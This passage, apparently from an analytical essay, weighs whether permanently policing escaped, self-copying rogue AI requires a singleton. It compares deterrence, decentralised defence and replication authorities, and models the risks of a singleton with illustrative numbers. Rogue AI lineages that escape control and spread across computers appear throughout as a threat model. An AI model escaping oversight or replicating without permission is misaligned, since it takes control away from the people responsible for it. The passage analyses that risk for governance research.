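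If a surprise attack can win, the multipolar order will probably end when somebody tries one, and the winner may establish a singleton. Otherwise, several powers could coexist for much longer than Herd expects. According to Eli Tyre, whom the post quotes, a pivotal act becomes necessary if military technology favours attackers or the more intelligent side, and if people can develop and use that technology cheaply or secretly. Evidence that defence was stronger, or that nobody could hide preparations for an attack, would weaken Herd's conclusion considerably.

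Herd's preferred solution also leads to a singleton. The first owners would agree to a worldwide halt on further AGI development, share the benefits and use their own AIs to enforce the halt. They would then build a superintelligence aligned with human values and let it act as a sovereign.

A war between AGI owners could disable every country's defences against rogue AI at once, so it would matter for policing even if no AI had escaped beforehand.

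### Independent powers that punish leaks

In the simplest multipolar alternative, each power polices its own territory and the others punish it if a rogue lineage gets out. Suppose lax policing saves a country $1 billion a year but adds 5 percentage points to its yearly chance of a serious leak, and other countries can trace half of all leaks to their source. Strict policing would then be cheaper only if the penalty for a leak were more than $40 billion.

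Punishing poor safeguards would work better. If inspectors had an 80% chance of discovering lax policing each year, a penalty of slightly more than $1.25 billion would be enough to deter it. They could also impose the penalty before any AI escaped, whereas nobody could collect a fine after final failure.

The eradication of smallpox shows that rival powers can achieve global coverage against a self-copying threat without a singleton. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. But smallpox was an easier target than a rogue AI, because no government benefited from letting it spread at home and its hosts gained nothing by carrying it.

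The same campaign shows how hard it is to enforce rules against strong members. The United States and Russia still keep laboratory stocks of the virus, and the organisation's member states have repeatedly postponed a decision to destroy them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar weakness. Nearly every country belongs to it, but India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea, which also has them, announced its withdrawal in 2003.

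Great powers could probably pressure a small country into policing its computers. They would find it much harder to pressure one another, especially if the country refusing to police its computers made a large share of the world's chips. Even a stable arrangement could fail after a shift in power, because a country that agreed to inspections when weak might refuse them once it became strong.

### Deterrence by sabotage

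In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state aggressively tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, attack the data centres. Rivals would have reason to act whether they expected the project to succeed or to get out of control, since either outcome could threaten their survival.

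This proposal directly addresses the weakest point of most treaties, which is constraining powerful members. No state needs permission from a higher authority to sabotage a dangerous project, and none is strong enough to be safe from sabotage. The proposal also discourages states from trying to create a singleton by force.

The threat of sabotage, which can deter a government with data centres to lose, works less well against a lineage that has already escaped. It can't deter a rogue AI that expects deletion anyway, and there may be no obvious target if the copies are running on thousands of privately owned computers. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore also recommended that states keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other dangerous groups.

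Sabotage would become harder as AI became more efficient. Suppose a dangerous project needs 100,000 chips today, and the number halves every two years. It would need about 3,100 chips in ten years and fewer than 100 in twenty. Rivals can see a giant data centre from space, but they might never find a project that fits in an office.

Each act of sabotage could also start a war. If states sabotaged one project every ten years, and each attack had a 2% chance of leading to an irreversible disaster, the risk would average 0.2% a year, or about 18% over a century. For a 90% chance of surviving the century, defenders can allow only about half that yearly risk from all causes combined.

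### Defence without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has argued for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without giving anyone central control. Examples include secure software, better air filtration and faster vaccine development. For rogue AI, the aim would be to make computers so hard to break into and societies so hard to damage that an escaped AI could achieve little.

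Such a defence can work without protecting every computer. Suppose a rogue AI has a reproduction number (R) of 2, its copies choose targets at random, and a protected computer always resists them. Protecting half the computers halves the successful attempts and brings R down to 1, so the lineage dies out if owners protect at least half. If R starts at 5, they must protect at least 80%. Health officials use the same calculation to work out how many people to vaccinate.

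A rogue AI would be harder to stop if it could tell which computers were vulnerable, because it would waste few attempts on the others. Defenders might then have to protect almost every computer. Buterin's approach relies largely on voluntary adoption, so the number of computers left vulnerable would depend on the owners least interested in security.

If this kind of defence were strong enough, nobody would have to enforce rules against powerful states, since even a rogue AI released by a state would do little harm. That would remove much of the case for a singleton. But the defence would have to stay ahead of attackers indefinitely, even in biology, where defenders are weakest.

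### An authority over replication alone

States could instead create one international body with authority only over AI replication. It would license large-scale copying of advanced AI, inspect data centres, order a halt if something went wrong and remove unlicensed copies in any country. It would have no power over taxes, borders or most laws.

One possible model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and can report violations to the UN Security Council. But any of the council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto action. A replication authority with the same structure could discover that a permanent member was sheltering a rogue AI and still be unable to act.

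To enforce its rules against a great power, the body would need a method that no government could block. One possibility is chips that stop working unless authorities in several countries keep renewing the chips' permission to run. If each renewal always covered every chip in the world, no country could shut down its rivals' computers without shutting down its own.

But the body's authority might not stay narrow. Companies routinely start new copies of their models to serve customers, so a regulator that licensed replication would affect much of the ordinary use of AI. If AI did a large share of the world's work, whoever decided which copies could run would in effect control much of the economy.

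The table compares the alternatives.

| Arrangement | Does it cover the whole world? | Could it last indefinitely? | Can it restrain its strongest members? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several powers that punish leaks | Yes, if they also cover weak states | Only while the balance of power supports it | Rarely |
| Deterrence by sabotage | It covers large projects but not scattered copies | Less likely as dangerous projects get smaller | Yes, but at the risk of war |
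| Decentralised defence | Only where people adopt it | Only if defence stays ahead of attack | No, but it might not need to |
| Replication authority subject to vetoes | Yes, in principle | Only while the great powers agree | No |
| Replication authority that nobody can veto | Yes | Possibly | Yes |

### Is the claim true by definition?

Only the last arrangement in the table could meet all three requirements, and it would be very close to a singleton. To enforce rules everywhere and forever, even against its strongest members, it would need to be able to defeat every serious challenge to its authority, which is the first of the two powers in Bostrom's definition.

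A permanent alliance would also count as a singleton. Bostrom imagines that advanced minds might one day be able to prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance, perhaps by letting others inspect and control their motives. After a war, the winning alliance could enforce basic laws on all its members. Bostrom calls this "a kind of singleton", and lists a stable alliance of leading powers as one form a singleton could take.

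Permanent policing therefore requires a singleton almost by definition, because "singleton" here means little more than an arrangement capable of policing permanently. That arrangement could be a treaty, a world republic or a superintelligent AI. These would be very different to live under, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one over another. The stronger claim that policing requires a world government or a dominant AI does not follow from any of these arguments.

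Even the weaker claim rules out any permanent arrangement that a great power can leave. A body that controlled only AI replication might not count as a singleton, because Bostrom's second condition is effective control over major features of the world.

Some ways of surviving don't require a singleton, even in the broad sense. Defences might become so strong that escaped AIs were harmless, or people might stop building AIs that could escape. Policing might also be needed only for a limited time. A multipolar order with a 0.5% chance of catastrophic breakdown each year has about an 86% chance of lasting 30 years, so anyone who expects the dangerous period to be short can reasonably accept an arrangement that would eventually fail.

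A singleton can, by definition, prevent threats to its supremacy, but a real institution could only approach that standard. Bostrom considers how a singleton might hold together as it spread through space. It could make every colony want to obey its basic laws, and tighten its checks as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. As with any yearly risk, that chance would also have to fall fast enough to limit the cumulative risk.

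### International arrangements in late 2026

No existing institution comes close to meeting these requirements. On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The French presidency's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and the signatories propose to manage them through cooperation between separate authorities.

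Reports differ on how many governments and companies signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The copy on the Dutch government's website, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments, including Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

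The declaration would help mainly with prevention and detection. Developers promise to build mechanisms that can shut down models "within their control", which would not help once a model has escaped. Signatories also see value in quickly sharing information about serious incidents in which people lose control of an AI. They agree to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help, but leave safety standards and oversight to national authorities. Stanciuc notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk.

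Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for something stronger. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, he urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. Participants urged support for an international effort to keep the most advanced models under human control.

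The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for advanced AI and common methods of checking its risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. Two UN bodies could make agreement easier. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice, and an international scientific panel gives them all the same evidence. But neither body's role includes inspecting data centres or ordering governments to remove a rogue AI.

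The proposal also faces practical obstacles. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so a successor will have to take it forward. The United States has so far taken a looser approach. President Trump's September agreement with leading executives focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

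Even if countries agreed on a framework within the year, they would still have to decide who could enforce it. If they left enforcement to the Security Council, the United States and China could each veto measures against themselves. The framework might then cover every country on paper but be unenforceable against the two that build most of the world's strongest AI models.

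## Would a singleton end the risk or replace it?

A singleton could also fail by collapsing, falling into the hands of someone who abuses it, or making a mistake that nobody can undo. If it has even a small constant chance of failing each year, it will eventually fail, just as a policing regime would. Whether it makes the world safer depends on how its own risk compares with the risk it removes.

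### Adding the singleton's own risk

A world with a singleton faces two hazards, which add together. The external hazard is the remaining risk from rogue lineages, and the internal hazard is the chance that the singleton itself fails irreversibly. Statisticians call these competing risks because whichever failure happens first rules out the other.

Suppose rogue lineages pose a 0.5% annual hazard of final failure without a singleton, and that a singleton would cut this to 0.05% but add a 0.3% annual hazard of causing final failure itself. Over 200 years, the cumulative hazard is 1.0 without the singleton and 0.7 with it, so the chance of survival rises from 37% to 50%. The chance that rogue lineages cause final failure falls from 63% to 7%, but the singleton has a 43% chance of causing it.

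| Internal hazard per year | Total hazard per year | Survival after 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 74% |
| 0.3% | 0.35% | 50% |
| 0.45% | 0.5% | 37%, the same as without a singleton |
| 1% | 1.05% | 12% |

The ranking reverses when the internal hazard reaches 0.45%, the amount of external hazard the singleton removes. Below that point, most of the remaining danger can still come from the singleton. In the example, eliminating rogue AI would raise the chance of survival only from 50% to 55%, while halving the internal hazard would raise it to 67%.

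Creating a singleton may also be dangerous, since it could require a war or put the wrong people in charge. If creating it carries a one-time 10% chance of irreversible disaster, the singleton in the example needs about 70 years to make up for that risk, or about 190 years if the chance is 25%. In either case, anyone who expects the dangerous period to last only 50 years should prefer not to create one.

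The world could recover from some internal failures. Suppose two thirds of the internal hazard is the chance of a peaceful collapse, after which the world again faces a risk of 0.5% a year. The chance of surviving 200 years is then 67%, compared with 50% if every internal failure were final. On these numbers, a singleton that collapses peacefully does less damage than one that goes wrong and stays in power.

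A singleton might also reduce risks other than rogue AI. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that global institutions that could settle disputes would make great-power wars and arms races less likely and cooperation easier. They reject Thorstad's estimate that unity would make governments care about at most 20 times as many people, because the main benefit would come from removing the rivalry itself. If a singleton also eliminated a 0.1% yearly risk of civilisation-ending war, it would be worth having as long as its internal hazard was no more than 0.55%.

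Jebari and Adler concede that the size of the reduction is hard to predict. The reduction may also come late. The political scientist Alexander Wendt, whom they cite, thinks a world state is inevitable and guesses that it will take about 200 years. At a risk of 0.5% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting that long.

### How an institution could last for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the most detailed case for a tiny internal hazard. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues the same goals for at least millions of years. They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself.

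The institution must first preserve its goals. Written rules are not enough, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. It could instead store whole AI minds, or digital copies of human brains, and consult them about situations its founders never imagined.

Digital storage can preserve those minds almost perfectly. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of corruption between checks, and the institution restores the majority version at each check. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and with 11, about once in 2 billion. The institution would also keep copies in many places, so that an earthquake or a fire couldn't destroy them all.

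The institution must then act on those goals. AI systems that share them would do every essential job, so no human soldiers or officials could stage a coup or refuse to work. Finnveden and colleagues think aligning these systems would be easier than solving the usual alignment problem, because they need only human-level ability and don't have to outperform unaligned rivals, which the institution can ban.

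Error correction can't stop an AI's goals from shifting as it learns, because they can shift even when every step of the computation is correct. For important decisions, the institution would therefore start fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and take a majority vote. It would also often reset its working systems to a tested state. If change remained a concern, it could halt all technological and philosophical development.

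Finally, a singleton must stop anyone from overthrowing it. It could assign one loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Watching 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would be about $400 per person per year after 30 years.

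Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power, or settling space outside its control. They also expect that error correction and supervision could make self-copying programs very unlikely to arise by accident.

They list a few events that could still end such an institution:

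- It might meet an alien civilisation of similar or greater strength, though probably not for billions of years.
- Usable energy will eventually run out.
- Some unknown physical event might affect the whole universe.
- A cyberattack might do worldwide damage because power is so centralised.

Natural disasters worry them less, since an AI civilisation with nuclear power could survive several years without sunlight.

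Finnveden and colleagues are confident that an institution could store its goals and defend itself, but less confident that its AI systems would stay faithful to those goals. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, because an institution that accepts total stagnation could last that long. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the total hazard must be about 1 in 10 million a year, which is more than 30,000 times lower than in the example.

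*AGI and Lock-in* argues that lock-in is possible, not that it is likely. Holden Karnofsky had already named lock-in as a weak point in his case that this century is unusually important, acknowledging in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that it was supported only by some informal notes by Riedel, with no in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but nobody has built even a small institution of the kind it describes.

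Another difficulty, specific to rogue AI, is that the institution needs aligned AI. If people knew how to build that, far fewer AIs would go rogue in the first place. Suppose that solving alignment reduces the yearly risk without a singleton from 0.5% to 0.2%. If the external hazard with a singleton is still 0.05%, the singleton helps only if its internal hazard is below 0.15%. If people don't solve alignment, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, and a singleton built from such systems would itself be the disaster it was meant to prevent.

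The institution wouldn't have to be perfect from the start. Its founders could make it stable for a few decades, then use that time to make it last for centuries. If the total hazard were 0.35% a year in the first century and fell tenfold each century after that, the chance of never failing would be about 68%.

Finnveden and colleagues also point out that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. This is the same compounding argument, except that the end state can be good or bad. Suppose the world has a 0.5% chance each year of losing to rogue AI, a 0.2% chance of forming a good and permanent singleton, and a 0.1% chance of forming a terrible one. In the long run, the chance of ending up with the good singleton is only 25%.

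### Permanent totalitarianism

The economist Bryan Caplan regards a lasting world dictatorship as a catastrophe in its own right. In a chapter he quoted on Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000. He warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for creating such a government, and that "unification itself is the greater threat".

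Caplan noted on Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes of the past did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao. According to Finnveden and colleagues, Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries. He also thinks Soviet officials lost faith in their system because they saw richer and happier societies abroad.

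The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues on The Volokh Conspiracy that if a world government became totalitarian, there would be no foreign rivals to overthrow it or show its subjects a freer way to live. AI enforcers and longer lives for leaders could remove other ways such a regime might end.

Suppose foreign pressure, succession and revolt each have a 1% chance per year of ending a totalitarian regime. The regime would then last about 33 years on average. Without foreign rivals or succession, the average would rise to 100 years. If AI enforcers also cut the chance of a successful revolt to 0.01% a year, it would rise to 10,000 years. The effect of longer lives is uncertain, however. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer.

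Such a regime might police rogue AI perfectly, but people would have permanently lost control of their future. A count of escapes would not include that loss, so the competing-risks calculation should count it as part of the internal hazard.

Caplan's 5% is only about 0.005% a year over the 1,000 years in which the government might emerge. But the 5% also covers futures in which no world government forms. If there were a 20% chance of a world government, and permanent totalitarianism required one, the chance of permanent totalitarianism given a world government would be 25%. If all that risk came at the founding, it would take about 190 years for the singleton in the earlier example to be worth the risk.

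Caplan's comparison also depends on his view of the other dangers. In 2008, nuclear war was the only danger in the book that gave him pause, though the book also covered AI. Someone who puts the risk from rogue AI at 0.5% a year expects almost certain failure within 1,000 years, and could reasonably accept a 25% chance of tyranny to avoid it. But if the true risk is only 0.05% a year, and a singleton cuts it to 0.005% while adding the same 0.3% yearly internal hazard, the chance of surviving 200 years falls from 90% to 54%. People who overestimate the risk from rogue AI could therefore increase the total risk by creating a singleton.

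### Decay and shared error

A singleton might also become more dangerous as it ages. In the Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that many complex systems decay. As programmers change a large piece of software, parts that used to be separate come to depend on each other. Each further change becomes harder, until the owners rewrite the software from scratch. Legal systems become tangled in a similar way. Hanson also cites a 2023 survival analysis by Scheffer and colleagues as evidence that premodern states weakened with age.

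Industries and ecosystems renew themselves because new members replace old ones. Hanson leaves open whether global governance would behave more like an industry or a single ageing company. A true singleton looks more like the company, because nothing outside it could take its place.

Suppose a singleton starts with an internal hazard of 0.1% a year, and decay raises that hazard by 2% each year. After about 75 years, the world would be safer without it, given the same external risks as before. After about 125 years, it would have done more harm than good overall. People would do best to dissolve it at year 75, but its founders would have designed it to resist that.

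Not all of Hanson's evidence implies a rising hazard. Older companies grow more slowly, but their death rate doesn't seem to depend on age. An institution run by AI could also avoid some decay by resetting its staff. But its staff would be software, and software decays through deliberate changes, which error correction doesn't prevent. If the institution refused all changes, its defences would stop improving, and any constant hazard that remained would eventually destroy it.

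Hanson also applied compounding risk to a single decision-maker. On Overcoming Bias, he considered someone whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person has to get through 1,000 months in a row. One reader assumed that a world government had the same yearly suicide rate as an individual, about 13 in 100,000, and calculated that it would have a 99% chance of lasting a century but only a 26% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

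Other readers objected that governments have safeguards against passing moods, and that several powers can already do enormous damage. Both sides are partly right, because the best number of powers depends on how far a mistake spreads. Suppose five independent powers each have a 1% chance per year of making a terrible decision. If any one of them can doom everyone, the yearly risk is 4.9%, and a singleton with the same 1% chance is safer. If each can ruin only its own territory, all five would be ruined in the same year about once in 10 billion years on average, and a singleton is far more dangerous.

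Releasing a rogue AI is a mistake that spreads across borders, which is a reason to favour a singleton. But a singleton that governs everything would also expose everyone to its other mistakes. With several independent governments, a bad economic policy or a stifling official ideology may ruin only one country.

A more competent world government would not necessarily be safer. Hanson doubts that a world government of any existing type would last long, but thinks one might run competently under futarchy, a system he proposed. Voters would choose measurable goals, and the government would use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines such a government with the goal of preserving itself while pleasing its residents. It might block every rival while its population, though comfortable, shrinks towards extinction.

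Robin Hanson's *Dangers of Competent Governance*, on Overcoming Bias, adds that strong government reduces the competition that would otherwise weed out harmful cultures. Hanson expects the world to benefit in the long run if places with good goals thrive while others decline. Under a singleton, there may be no separate places left to compete in this way.

### Why stability preserves mistakes

Anything that prevents people from corrupting a singleton may also prevent them from fixing it. Locked rules, loyal enforcers and the ability to restore the system from saved copies all protect whatever the founders chose, including their errors.

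Suppose the founders have a 20% chance of making a serious mistake, which would create a 1% yearly risk of irreversible disaster until someone fixes it. If the singleton is open to change, people have a 5% chance each year of fixing the mistake, but there is also a 0.05% chance each year that someone makes a fatal change. If it is very open, these chances rise to 50% and 0.5%. The table leaves out every other risk.

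| Openness to change | Survival after 200 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Closed from the start | 83% | 80% |
| Open | 87% | 59% |
| Very open | 37% | 0.7% |
| Open for 100 years, then closed | 92% | 92% |

Over 200 years, some openness is better than none. Over 1,000 years, permanent openness is worse than closing the singleton at once, because the founders make their mistake only once, but the risk of a fatal change continues for as long as the singleton stays open. The best policy in the table is to stay open long enough to find mistakes and then close.

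Nobody would know when that moment had come. A mistake that did no harm until year 500 would still be there after the century of openness, and by the time it did harm, nobody could fix it. Whoever holds power may also be tempted to close early, perhaps sincerely believing that all the important mistakes have been found.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It could protect elections from coups without deciding who should win them. This would remove some ways of corrupting the institution, but voters could still make a fatal choice. The yearly chance of such a choice would have to keep falling for the cumulative hazard to stay finite.

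### Limits, expiry dates and dispersed copies

A partial answer is to limit the singleton's mandate, for example to controlling AI replication. Its mistakes would then do less damage, and people could still escape bad national policies by moving. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* warns that under a full world government they could not "vote with their feet". But an authority with fewer powers might also miss more rogue lineages. If the limits cut the annual internal hazard from 0.3% to 0.1% and raised the annual external hazard from 0.05% to 0.1%, the chance of surviving 200 years would be 67% instead of 50%. This benefit would be lost if the authority later expanded its powers.

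A renewal clause would end the authority's powers unless its members regularly voted to extend them. This could make some otherwise permanent mistakes temporary. Suppose the clause makes half of the 0.3% internal hazard recoverable, so the total hazard falls to 0.2% a year. Suppose also that members vote every 20 years, with a 5% chance each time of letting a well-run authority lapse. Each lapse leaves the world without the authority for ten years, at a hazard of 0.5% a year. The lapses add less than 0.01 percentage points to the average yearly hazard, and the chance of surviving 200 years is about 66%.

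A corrupt singleton could ignore a renewal clause, since by definition no outside power could make it obey. The clause would work better if the authority's enforcement systems physically stopped working without renewal, for example because they ran on chips that needed fresh permission from several countries. Those countries could then stop the authority, so it would no longer be quite a singleton.

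Dispersed copies lower the hazard from accidents and random errors, but not from a weakness that all the copies share. Copying the founders' values, for example, also copies their mistakes. Independent settlements with different values would protect better against those mistakes, but policing might fail in any one of them.

Dividing power is another option. According to Jebari and Adler, the political scientist Daniel Deudney opposes a centralised world state and would require several separate authorities to agree before anyone could use the most destructive weapons. Suppose three independent authorities control a drastic measure, such as shutting down the world's data centres. Each has a 1% chance of approving it when it isn't needed and a 2% chance of refusing it when it is.

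| Approval needed | Chance of a wrongful shutdown | Chance of failing to act in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One authority acting alone | 1% | 2% |
| All three | 1 in a million | 5.9% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% |

Compared with a single authority, requiring all three authorities to agree nearly eliminates wrongful shutdowns but almost triples the chance of failing to stop a real escape. Requiring any two to agree makes both failures less likely than under a single authority, provided the authorities' errors are independent. Deudney expects such a system of mutual control to be stable, but only while Earth is the only geopolitical actor.
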